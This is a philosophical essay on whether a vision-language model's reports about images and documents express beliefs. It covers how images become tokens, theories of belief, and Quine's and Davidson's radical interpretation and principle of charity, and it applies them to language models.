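# Whether a Language Model's Descriptions of Images and Documents Are Evidence of Belief

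## What a model's report about an image or document is, and what belief means here

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A vision-language model also takes images as input. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and summarise contracts. The descriptions have the same form as a person's, such as "There is a red mug beside a laptop." When a person looking at a desk sincerely says this, listeners conclude that the person believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever right to conclude the same about a language model. According to one argument, a speaker has beliefs only if its reports about its immediate situation are mostly correct.

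Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a red mug beside an open laptop and asks what is on the desk, and the model answers, "A red mug next to a laptop." That answer is a perceptual report, meaning a model's statement about an image or document supposedly in its current input. The term does not imply that the model has experiences. The photograph is the immediate stimulus, the material in the input when the model makes the report.

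If a model correctly reports that a photograph shows a mug and a laptop, the report alone is little evidence of belief. The model may have identified both objects from the pixels, or it may have identified the mug and guessed the laptop, because mugs in photographs of desks are often near one. Even if every word came from the pixels, a machine can turn patterns into accurate words much as a supermarket scanner turns stripes into prices, and we don't say the scanner has beliefs about groceries. To distinguish these possibilities, we need to know something about how the model gets from the photograph to the sentence.

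### From photograph to sentence

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes a design in which the software first cuts the grid into small squares called patches, for example 16 pixels on a side. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels gives 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in total, and the mug might cover sixty of them.

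An image encoder, a trained neural network, then converts each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Self-attention in the encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a curved strip of red also reflects the rim and handle around it. A small connecting network converts the resulting vectors to the language model's format and often merges neighbouring ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one.

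The number of vectors that remain varies. Google's Gemma 3 represents an image with 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026). For its successor, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists five upper limits, from 70 to 1,120. With a low limit, each vector has to represent a larger part of the scene, so small lettering on the mug is more likely to be lost. Still, much of an image is redundant for any one answer. Gu and colleagues trained two models to discard 80 per cent of their image vectors partway through processing, and the models kept 90 to 96 per cent of their usual performance at reading charts and text in photographs. The remaining vectors had already absorbed some of the information in the discarded ones.

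The image vectors then join the user's text. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), the language model receives one sequence,

(v₁, …, vₘ, t₁, …, tₙ),

where each v comes from the image and each t stands for a token, a word or piece of a word, in the prompt. The summary of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL in *A failure of Imagination* (2026) makes the same point in words: the patch vectors go into the context like the vector of any other token.

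From this sequence the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole report w₁, …, wₖ is therefore a product:

p(w₁, …, wₖ | v, t) = ∏ p(wᵢ | v, t, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

Each word depends on the image, the prompt and the words already produced, and on the order in which they appear. Gu and colleagues explain that in Gemma 3, image vectors can draw on one another but not on a question that follows them. So the model encodes the mug the same way whether the user then asks about its colour or its price. The question affects only what later positions take from that encoding.

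Some models have no separate encoder. Ogata and Nakashima (2026) distinguish two other designs in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*. One turns the image into discrete codes, entries in a fixed list that the model handles like extra words. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, turns a 512 by 512 image into 1,024 codes from a list that the developers added to the vocabulary after the text tokens. The other design feeds image patches almost raw into the language model, as in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

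Ogata and Nakashima investigated where encoder-free models do the work of an encoder. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activations, to identify which of 31 concepts an image showed. For the encoder-free Gemma 4, probe accuracy rose from 8.4 per cent where the image enters the language model to 95.5 per cent at the 21st layer. For Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, accuracy was 94.2 per cent at the point of entry. Since different parts do this work in different models, it makes sense to ask about the beliefs of the whole system, including any encoder.

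### How a document enters

A typed document reaches the model in fewer steps than an image. The software splits it into tokens and looks up a vector for each. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a token's initial vector carries no information about its neighbours. Layers of self-attention add that context, so "bank" in a mortgage contract gets a different vector from "bank" in a fishing guide. The document's tokens are in the same sequence as the user's question, and the model can copy the exact wording.

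The model processes a scanned page or a photograph of a receipt as an image instead, so it receives the letters as patches. It can therefore misread a character in a scan, which cannot happen with typed text. With either kind of input, it can attach the right figure to the wrong line of an invoice.

A report about a document is faithful if it matches what the document says, whether or not the document is true. If a lease gives the wrong street number and the model repeats it, the report is faithful to the lease but misdescribes the building. When someone asks what the lease says, a faithful report is correct.

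### Words the input does not supply

In the product above, the probability of each word depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written. After "A red mug next to a", ordinary English makes "laptop", "book" and "plate" likely even without the image. A user who asks "What colour is the mug on the desk?" has already told the model that there is a mug and a desk. If the photograph shows the mug from the side, so its contents are hidden, the model may still write "a mug of coffee". With a document, the phrase "payable within 30 days" can come from the invoice in the input or from the many invoices in the training data.

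These expectations come from training. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the first phase rewards the model for predicting how existing text continues and does not directly push it to represent truth. Later phases add other rewards, such as human ratings of answers. When a report includes a word that the input does not support, the result is a hallucination. But expectations also supply correct words, since mugs often do stand beside laptops, and the finished sentence does not show which words came from the input and which came from expectations.

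The model may still use the picture. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text, and the argument seems especially good for captions, because a model that uses the photograph will predict its description better than one that relies on what descriptions usually contain. The training objective allows the model to use both sources, and how much it relies on each can change within a sentence. The word "red" may depend heavily on the image while "laptop" hardly does.

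### What it would be to believe the report

A belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder says and does. A person who believes there is a mug beside the laptop will mention it when asked, keep an elbow clear of it and reach for it to take a drink. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representation and dispositions to act. The theories differ over which of the two makes a state a belief.

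According to interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for a good explanation: its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation because there is no independent way to determine when the apple wants this. "She wants coffee and believes the café sells it" is a good one, even though physics would in principle be more exact. On this view, whether the model believes there is a red mug beside the laptop depends on how well attributing that belief predicts its other outputs, such as its answers about whether the desk holds anything breakable or where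 not to put a stack of papers. The view requires neither consciousness nor a particular kind of internal state for belief. It does require desires, because a belief shows itself only in what the system does to get what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models in this way, because if small changes of wording substantially change a model's behaviour, it may have no steady set of beliefs and goals that could explain that behaviour.

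According to representationalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a model believes that the mug is red only if it has an internal state with that content and the state plays the right causal role in producing what the model does. Researchers found evidence of this kind in a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and when the researchers altered those activations, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The second step is essential because a model can contain information without using it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples,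 but the pond does not represent the word. Even a state that the system uses may fall short of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that the field lacks a rigorous account of when an internal state is belief-like, and they propose conditions for one.

The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same model. An interpretationist would attribute beliefs to beings with an alien anatomy and human-like behaviour on the basis of their behaviour alone, while a representationalist would first want to examine what was inside them. Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist's question is the easier of the two to settle for language models, because researchers have complete access to the models' internals. They find the present evidence on belief inconclusive under either view.

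On both views, a belief about this particular mug would be temporary. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, from its activations, which are computed anew for each input. The general expectation that mugs stand near laptops is in the weights. Any belief about the user's desk would have to be in the activations, unless it is only the general expectation applied again.

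### Correct, dependent on the input, believed

The mug report therefore raises three separate questions: whether it is correct, whether it depends on the input, and whether the model believes it. Anyone with the photograph can check whether the report is correct. Input dependence is how much the report would change if someone changed or removed the image, so one answer about one photograph cannot show it. Judging whether the model believes the report requires evidence from its further behaviour, its internal states, or both, depending on the theory of belief.

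A report can be correct without depending on the input. Suppose an experimenter edits the laptop out of the photograph and the model still answers "A red mug next to a laptop." The original answer was right about the laptop but depended little on the laptop in the picture. The extreme case is the mirage, a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. A report can also depend on the input and be wrong. For example, a model may describe an orange mug under a warm lamp as "red", an error caused by the pixels.

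A model might also believe something false. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. This is a hallucination, but attributing the belief to the model could still be useful, because it helps predict that the model will later place Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's later answers about Lu contradicted one another badly enough, attributing the belief would no longer be useful. A model that was this inconsistent on every subject would have no beliefs at all by interpretationist standards. Correct answers aren't decisive either. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and can make errors despite having it.

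A report can depend on its input without expressing a belief. Lederman and Mahowald use the photocopier as an example of a machine that produces meaningful text without having beliefs. A photocopy of a lease reproduces every word, and if one clause changes, the copy changes too. No language model's report could depend on a document more closely. But the copier does nothing else with the lease, and it can't answer whether the tenant may keep a dog. A person can also hold a belief without present input. Someone who left a mug beside the laptop this morning can say where it is with both eyes shut, whether or not there is a photograph of it.

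## Theory: why reports about the immediate situation must be mostly correct

A listener who knows no English and hears "There's a mug beside the laptop" has to work out what the words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time. Radical interpretation is the task of doing this with only the speaker's observable behaviour and circumstances as evidence. Considering how anyone could succeed at this task leads to the correctness constraint, the claim that a speaker's reports about its immediate stimulus must be mostly correct for anyone to interpret the speaker as having beliefs about that stimulus.

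### A linguist without a dictionary

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a villager says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and note whether the villager assents, dissents or does neither. She can't just wait for more remarks. If the language has separate sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", a villager who comments on a white rabbit will usually say only one of them, so she won't learn that he would have accepted the other two.

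To do this, the linguist needs to know which of the villager's responses means yes. Quine suggests repeating the villager's own remarks back to him, because his usual response to this is probably "yes". This works only if people generally agree with what they have just said, so the linguist assumes the villager has a little good sense before she has translated anything.

The linguist also has to check what causes the assent. If someone is away all day tracking a giraffe, a villager will assent to the sentence that reports it whatever she shows him. So she asks, presents something new, and asks again. If the answer changes, the new thing caused the change. Quine based his definition of stimulus meaning on this test. A stimulation s belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence S, for one speaker at one time, if the speaker would dissent from S after some other stimulation s′ and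 then assent to S after s. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way with "assent" and "dissent" swapped, and the two together are the stimulus meaning of S. "Rabbit" is a good translation of "Gavagai" if the two have nearly the same stimulus meaning. A stimulation, for Quine, is a short stretch of input to the senses, such as the changing pattern of light at the eye, so a convincing fake rabbit gives the same stimulation as a real one.

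The method suits some sentences better than others. Two people looking at the same man will rarely disagree about whether his scarf is red, but they may disagree about "Bachelor", because the answer depends on what they know of his life. An observation sentence is one whose acceptance depends on what is currently stimulating the speaker. Quine measures how observational a sentence is by how closely its stimulus meanings agree across speakers. "Red" is highly observational, and "Rabbit" is slightly less so because background knowledge can affect assent. For example, a villager who knows that a certain fly stays near rabbits may assent to "Gavagai" after seeing the fly and a slight movement in the grass, when the linguist can't tell what is there.

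Quine thought that the more a sentence's acceptance depends on present stimulation, the less room there is for error. Mistakes come in through memory, inference and theory, so a sentence whose acceptance depended on present stimulation alone would leave no room for them. The linguist also has a practical reason not to call a villager's observation sentences false. At this stage her translations rest entirely on matching his verdicts with stimulations, so a mismatch is a reason to change the translation. She can attribute a mismatch to his error only occasionally, to keep the translation simple. Once she is fluent, she can disagree with him as his neighbours do.

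Quine reasons similarly about logic. If a translation has the villagers accepting "p and not p", he concludes that the translator has mistranslated "and" or "not". More generally, he holds that startlingly false assertions probably reflect a hidden difference of language, because bad translation is more likely than that much silliness. In a footnote he cites N. L. Wilson's "principle of charity", a rule for interpreting a name as referring to whichever individual makes the most statements true. Philosophers now use the phrase for the broader rule that an interpreter should choose the interpretation that makes the speaker largely right and consistent.

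### Belief and meaning at once

Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, a collection of essays from the 1980s and 1990s, starts from the same evidence and draws a stronger conclusion. His interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. She can know that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what it means or which belief it expresses, so her evidence does not assume what she is trying to find out.

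Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, writes the typical finding as a law about a speaker called Karla:

other things being equal, Karla holds s true if and only if p.

Let s be "Gavagai" and p be "there is a rabbit nearby". The law would hold if "Gavagai" meant there is a rabbit nearby and Karla noticed rabbits, which is the obvious explanation. It would also hold if "Gavagai" meant there is a hat nearby and Karla took every rabbit, and nothing else, for a hat. Whether Karla holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Ellis reports in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson called holding true a "vector" of the two, and that he borrowed his solution from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory, which is to hold one factor fixed and solve for the other.

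Davidson holds belief fixed by having the interpreter assume that, where both parties can observe the circumstances, the speaker believes what the interpreter can see to be so. If a rabbit is in plain view, the interpreter assumes that Karla believes there is a rabbit, and so takes "Gavagai" to mean that there is one. This rules out the hat theory, which would make Karla wrong every time.

Ludwig separates two parts of this charity. Under correspondence, the interpreter treats the speaker as mostly right about the speaker's surroundings, and under coherence, as largely rational. The two can conflict. Suppose Karla points at a distant tree stump, says "Gavagai", and creeps towards it with a net. The interpreter could keep the report true by translating "Gavagai" as "rabbit or stump", but then Karla's use of the net makes no sense. If she mistook the stump for a rabbit, and wants a rabbit,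 everything else she does is reasonable. An interpreter can use the idea of a false belief to explain such cases. They also involve desire, and Davidson later thought that an interpreter must take desires into account from the start.

An interpreter can attribute this mistake to Karla only because she has already found Karla right about many things. To say that Karla took the stump for a rabbit, the interpreter needs reason to think that Karla has beliefs about rabbits, such as that they are animals and that a net will hold one. If Karla's other remarks and actions showed none of this, nothing would make what she said about the stump a mistake about rabbits rather than a mistake about hats or a meaningless noise.

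Davidson also argues that, in the plainest cases, a belief is about whatever typically causes it. Suppose a speaker says "Raton" whenever a mouse appears and at no other time. A competent interpreter will take him to mean, and to believe, that a mouse is present. If he said it for squirrels too, that interpretation would be wrong. If he says it when he sees a lifelike mechanical mouse, the interpreter can show him the clockwork and see whether he takes the word back. The situations that normally cause a basic belief also determine the conditions in which it is true, so the interpreter doesn't first discover what his beliefs are about and then check separately whether they are true.

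Davidson matches sentences with things in the world, such as rabbits and mice, whereas Quine matched them with patterns of sensory stimulation. Those patterns could stay the same even if the world were quite different, so a speaker whose words got their meaning only from stimulation might be wrong about nearly everything else.

### Scoring two translations

An invented example shows how much of a speaker's correctness comes from the interpreter. Suppose a speaker says "Tamek" in 50 situations that the interpreter also observes. In 31 of them a red cup is in plain view, and in 13 some other red thing is, such as a tomato. Another 4 have a brown cup under a warm lamp, and 2 have a grey stone at dusk. The interpreter is deciding whether to translate "Tamek" as "Red" or "Cup".

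If "Tamek" means "Red", the speaker is right 44 times out of 50, or 88 per cent. If it means "Cup", he is right 35 times, or 70 per cent. His behaviour is the same in both cases. The interpreter will prefer "Red" partly because it makes him right more often, so she can't then cite the 88 per cent as independent evidence that he is reliable about colours.

The utterances alone aren't enough to determine the translation, since "Something is here" would also be true all 50 times. As Quine saw, the interpreter also needs to know when the speaker says no. Suppose she asks "Tamek?" in ten more situations, six with a white cup and four with only green leaves, and he says no every time.

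| Translation of "Tamek" | Right in 50 utterances | Right in 10 dissents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 44 | 10 | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| "Cup" | 35 | 4 | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| "Something is here" | 50 | 0 | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| "Red, or a brown cup under a warm lamp, or a grey stone at dusk" | 50 | 10 | 60 of 60 (100%) |

Davidson's principle of charity asks the interpreter to make the speaker as intelligible as possible and to allow error where she can best explain it. If it only asked her to make as many reports true as possible, no one would ever be wrong, because a translation with a perfect score, like the last one, can be written for any speaker. "Red" leaves six errors, but they are easy to explain, because a warm lamp makes brown look red and dusk makes colours hard to judge. "Cup" has the speaker calling tomatoes cups in good light, which is harder to explain. The interpreter can also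 test "Red" by seeing whether the speaker takes "Tamek" back when he carries the brown cup to a window. If he does, he was wrong under the lamp.

Some of the correctness comes from the speaker. If he had said "Tamek" without regard to his surroundings, no short translation would have done much better than chance. The interpreter could still have fitted the first 60 verdicts with a long list of exceptions, but the list would have failed on the next ten, and she would probably have decided that "Tamek" was not a report. A short translation that keeps working in new situations is evidence that the speaker's verdicts vary with his surroundings in a stable way. The interpreter's part is to describe that stable pattern as mostly true belief. So Ellis describes agreement between speaker and interpreter as both something the interpreter discovers and something successful interpretation requires.

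The correctness constraint can't settle every choice between translations, because some translations make the speaker equally accurate. Quine noted that a villager would assent to "Gavagai" on exactly the same occasions whether the word applied to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit or to undetached rabbit parts. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its parts.

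### What "mostly" covers

No percentage of true beliefs separates believers from non-believers. Davidson warns that "there is no useful way to count beliefs", so saying that most of them are true has no clear numerical meaning. A woman who believes there is a red mug on her desk also believes that there is a mug on it, that something is on it and that it isn't bare, and these could be counted as one true belief or four. Davidson prefers to say that a belief is presumed true if it fits with a large body of the speaker's other beliefs. Reports are easier to count than beliefs, as the "Tamek" table shows, but the argument doesn't make 88 per cent a pass or 60 per cent a failure.

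The constraint applies to reports as a class, so any one of them can be false. It is compatible with illusions. A straight stick half under water looks bent to nearly everyone, and a person who calls it bent is making an intelligible mistake about a stick. A person can even make the same mistake regularly. Davidson describes someone who knows what a guanaco is, and that it is not a llama, yet says "That's a guanaco" whenever he sees a llama. His belief is still about guanacos because of its ties to his other concepts, such as camel, animal and domesticated. Some of those concepts must connect directly with things he has encountered.

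The argument applies most directly to sentences like "Gavagai" and "Raton", which speakers accept or reject depending on the circumstances. Davidson extends the presumption of truth to a speaker's other beliefs, but those get their content largely from their links to the simple cases and leave more room for error.

The constraint also concerns a speaker's record over time. Someone with a fever may spend a week reporting mice on the ceiling, so that nearly all his reports about the room that week are false. The reports are still about mice, because real mice caused his earlier uses of the word. Davidson similarly says that a person who wrongly thinks he sees water is having a thought about water because of his past dealings with it. A week of false reports, or one misleading room, therefore doesn't show that a speaker lacks beliefs. But if nothing had ever regularly caused the speaker's reports,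 Davidson says, they would have no content to be mistaken about.

### Whether Davidson ruled out massive error

So far the argument shows only that an interpreter will find a speaker mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. The two might share false beliefs. Davidson accepts that this often happens but denies that it could be the rule. In his 1983 essay "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", he imagines an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would cause a speaker to accept any sentence. This interpreter uses the same method as an ordinary one and also finds the speaker largely correct. Because the omniscient interpreter's standards are the true ones, the speaker really is largely correct. Davidson concludes that, given this method, it is "impossible correctly to hold that anyone could be mostly wrong about how things are."

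Commentators disagree about the basis for Davidson's claim that beliefs are mostly true. Eelink (2014), in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, reads the claim as resting on his causal theory of content, while Ellis stresses the method of interpretation. Davidson's essays contain both arguments. In 1983 he says he will take the position of a radical interpreter to ask what belief is, and his passage about the omniscient interpreter depends on that method to rule out massive error. In a later essay, "Epistemology Externalized", he argues more directly from causes that a response is about whatever systematically produces it, so we cannot be systematically wrong about whether there are cows or stars.

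Davidson retreated on some points. In the introduction to the collection, he wrote that there was no paper he would rather rewrite than the 1983 one, and that he was sorry to have given the impression that perception plays no part in belief. In "Afterthoughts", dated 1987, he said he had offered an account of communication and had never set out to refute the sceptic, though anyone who accepts the account "can tell the skeptic to get lost". He kept the thesis that belief is by its nature mostly true.

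Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker believes. On that assumption, a limit on what interpreters can attribute is also a limit on what anyone can believe. Ellis objects to the assumption. A philosopher who thinks of beliefs as inner representations can accept every point about interpreters and still hold that some believers are impossible to interpret. Ellis finds no independent defence of the assumption in Davidson's writings, though he doesn't claim that it is false. Appealing to an omniscient interpreter doesn't help, because if there were facts about belief beyond the reach of interpretation, someone who knew everything would know those too and would not need charity.

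The argument is strong for interpretationists, for whom the assumption is nearly a definition of belief. It gives representationalists much less reason to accept the correctness constraint, unless the causal theory of content persuades them on its own.

### Truth or reasonableness

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that interpretation needs charity. One of his arguments is that if Davidson were right, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which is absurd because they plainly do. Davidson accepts that scepticism cannot arise on his account, so they disagree only about whether this result is absurd. People have certainly felt such doubts for centuries, but a doubt can feel intelligible and still rest on a confusion about what beliefs are. The argument therefore won't persuade anyone who already agrees with Davidson.

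McGinn's positive proposal is more damaging because it gives the interpreter a way to separate belief from meaning without assuming that the speaker is right. He proposes that she attribute perceptual experiences first, and beliefs and meanings only afterwards. If she knows how things look to the speaker, she can work out what he is likely to believe, whether or not things are as they look.

*Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (Pautz 2021) describes Williams's account of Sally, an imagined human ancestor who has no language. Sally looks at a ripe tomato and picks it. Williams first determines what she perceives from the biological function of her inner state, which is to be caused by round red things. He then looks for the beliefs and desires that would make her most rational given that perception. Her behaviour alone would fit the perverse theory that she believes a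 lump of mud is there and wants to eat mud. Williams rejects this theory because what she perceives gives her no reason to believe that mud is there.

This kind of view relies largely on beliefs being reasonable, where Davidson relied on their being true. If someone had swapped the tomato for a wax one, Sally's belief would be false but still perfectly reasonable. A creature raised entirely among wax tomatoes could apparently be wrong about them all its life, since the function of its perceptual state comes from its ancestors' circumstances. Davidson would say that its belief was about wax tomatoes, the only things that had ever caused it. Pautz departs further from Davidson than Williams does, arguing that part of what Sally perceives depends only on her conscious experience, however that experience is connected with the outside world. Davidson refuses to start from experience because he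 thinks sensations cause beliefs but are not evidence for them.

Richard Grandy had proposed a milder change in 1973, the principle of humanity. Under this principle, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires whose connections to one another and to the world are as similar as possible to those of her own. She should expect the speaker to be right or wrong where she would have been in his place. In the "Tamek" example, humanity supports "Red" directly, because a warm lamp would have misled the interpreter too, whereas charity supports it only with the added clause about explicable error.

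With that clause, the two principles seldom lead to different interpretations of ordinary people in ordinary surroundings, who see well enough to be mostly right about cups and mice. The interpretations differ when the surroundings are misleading or the speaker has poor access to them. A visitor in a museum full of lifelike animal models may make one false report after another, and under the principle of humanity the interpreter can readily attribute every error to the visitor. The principle offers her less guidance when the speaker is so unlike her that she can't tell what she would have believed in its position.

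### Which cause a report is about

The causes of a person saying "Raton" include the mouse, the light it reflects, the pattern on the retina and the open door that let the mouse in. The principle that a belief is about its cause doesn't settle which of these the belief is about. Davidson describes the cause as uncertain in width, because it is unclear how much of the total situation matters, and in distance, because the causal chain runs from far outside the speaker to the surface of the skin and beyond.

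Davidson's answer is triangulation, which Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, regards as a development of charity. His model is a child learning to talk. The child makes a sound when a mouse appears, and the teacher, who also sees the mouse, rewards the sound. Each responds to the mouse and to the other. The light at the child's retina never reaches the teacher, so it can't be what they are both responding to. The causal lines leading to their responses meet at the mouse. As for the width of the cause, the relevant part of the situation is whatever regularly produces similar responses, and responses count as similar if other people find them so.

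Davidson also argues that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken. He thinks it can get that idea only by communicating with someone whose view of the same world may differ from its own.

Ludwig objects to both uses of triangulation. Against the claim about error, he describes someone who sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks towards it, and two minutes later finds a small withered tree there. Men don't turn into trees, so he has to give up one of his beliefs, and he has every reason to think that he was wrong before. The two contrasting views of the hillside belong to one person at different times. Ludwig also doubts that a thinker must actually have communicated with anyone, because he takes having a concept to mean being able to apply it when the occasion arises, whatever one's history. The hillside case shows that Davidson has not proved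 a second person necessary for the idea of error.

Ludwig concludes that triangulation gives minimal help in choosing the relevant cause. It excludes the light at one person's retina, but two people watching a mouse still have many causes in common, including the side of the mouse that faces them and the open door. Davidson would reply that people naturally group mouse appearances with each other and not with open doors. That is plausible, but then this shared tendency, rather than triangulation, picks out the mouse, and it would operate in each person separately.

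The correctness constraint still holds, but its meaning depends on how an interpreter resolves this difficulty. If the speaker says "Raton" of a mechanical mouse, he is right if the word is about the light reaching his eyes, because the light is of the usual kind, but wrong if it is about mice. The closer to the senses an interpreter places the subject of a report, the harder it is for the speaker to be mistaken. We therefore learn very little from being told that someone's reports are mostly correct until we know what they are about, and a vision-language model's reports could be about either the image or the scene in the photograph.

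## Theory: whether the constraint applies to language models

In radical interpretation, Karla's interpreter starts without a dictionary or any knowledge of her beliefs, and assumes that she is mostly right in order to work out what her words mean. A language model learned its words from text that people wrote, so an English reader who sees "A red mug next to a laptop" in its reply can take "mug" to mean mug before finding out how often the model is right about mugs. This reader doesn't need to assume that the model is mostly right, so correctness can serve as a test that the model could fail.

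Suppose a model receives 50 photographs of single cups, 40 orange and ten red, and calls every orange cup "red" and every red cup "orange". The model tells the two colours apart every time, however its words are interpreted. A reader who gives the words their English meanings would find 50 errors, but a linguist who met a stranger speaking this way would translate the stranger's "red" as "orange" and "orange" as "red", and would find all 50 reports true.

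The linguist's translation has a problem here that it might not have with the stranger. A model trained on English text will probably also write that blood is red and carrots are orange, and swapping "red" and "orange" would make those sentences false. The model's usage therefore gives some support to the English meanings, apart from its descriptions of pictures.

Only one of the two supports for the correctness constraint depends on the interpreter's ignorance of the language. The other is Davidson's claim that a basic belief is about whatever typically causes it, which concerns beliefs rather than words. A tourist who reads aloud from a Hungarian phrasebook produces a meaningful sentence but may not believe any of it. Similarly, knowing what "mug" means in English doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs about mugs. If the mugs in pictures did not affect when the model wrote "mug", Davidson's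 claim would still count against its having a belief about the mug in a particular picture.

### Whether the English meanings are given

Lederman and Mahowald explain how a model's sentences could have their ordinary meanings even if the model has no beliefs. The name "Shakespeare" in a photocopied biography refers to the poet because a causal chain links the copy to an author who wrote about him. To extend this account to new sentences, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They suggest that language models do something similar on a larger scale. The words inherit their meanings from the training text, and the sentences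 are meaningful as a whole because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

This account doesn't cover names that the model invents. Lederman and Mahowald describe a task in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and then describes the picture using those names. No earlier text can have given the names their reference. If the model calls one part "Velm", the reader is in the same position as Karla's interpreter, and has to compare the uses of "Velm" with the drawing. The reader will probably assume that the model is mostly right about where Velm is.

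A strict follower of Davidson would object to assuming that even the model's ordinary words have their usual English meanings. On this view, what a speaker's words mean depends on how and in what circumstances that speaker uses them, so whether the model speaks English is part of what the interpreter has to find out. But she can start with the hypothesis that it does and check this against the model's other sentences. If the hypothesis fits them, she can use it to assess the model's reports about pictures.

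Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the step altogether. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they think what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that it is false, because she meant the animal. By the same reasoning, if a model produced that sentence about a photograph of the window, there would be no fact about which kind of bat the word referred to. A reader could choose the interpretation that makes the report correct, but its correctness would then depend on the reader's choice.

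Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the right intentions. The software splits text into tokens by frequency, not meaning. The model then processes vectors and, they say, has no way of knowing whether these encode sentences, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. Training teaches it which tokens tend to follow which, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about those correlations. In their view, people find the output meaningful because they pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that readers can learn true things from it.

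One objection to Lederman and Mahowald relies on an imagined language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* text with the same statistics as English text would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. The conclusion drawn is that models respond to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility rather than to intelligibility itself.

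Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind models trained only on text, and the thought experiment seems to fail for models that also learn from captioned photographs. If "mug" meant cat in English*, people would write it under photographs of cats, and a model trained on those pairs would learn different weights. An accurate image description would therefore be some evidence that the model's use of "mug" depends on what mugs look like. Their claim that "bat" gets the same vector whichever bat is meant applies only to the vector the model first looks up. Later layers adjust that vector to the context, which can include a photograph.

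They require more than an accurate description, because a speaker must also have beliefs about what words mean and how an audience will understand them. However, they allow these attitudes to be implicit, and describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. For example, Sita intends to say that an animal is in the window if her thought that it is there explains her words. If an internal state representing the animal in a photograph explained why a model wrote "bat", the model would come close to meeting this description.

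### Scene, picture or tokens

Even when we know what the English words mean, it may be unclear what a report is about. "The mug is red" could describe the mug that stood on the desk, the picture in the file, or whatever information about the picture reached the language model. The same report can be right about one and wrong about another, as in these invented cases.

| What happened | Report | The desk | The picture | What reached the language model |
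|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red filter made a white mug look red | "The mug is red" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The image encoder lost the small lettering on a mug | "The mug has no writing on it" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Someone erased the laptop from the file | "There is no laptop" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A box hid the laptop and the model guessed | "There is a laptop" | Right | Unsupported | Unsupported |

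If the vectors are the stimulus, many apparent mistakes disappear, including the one about the lettering. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further, suggesting that a model could at most have beliefs about tokens, in which case it would have no beliefs about mugs. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply to the related worry that language models are cut off from the world. The texts that people produce stand between the model and the world, they say, but sense organs also stand between people and the world, and nobody concludes from this that people have beliefs only about their retinas.

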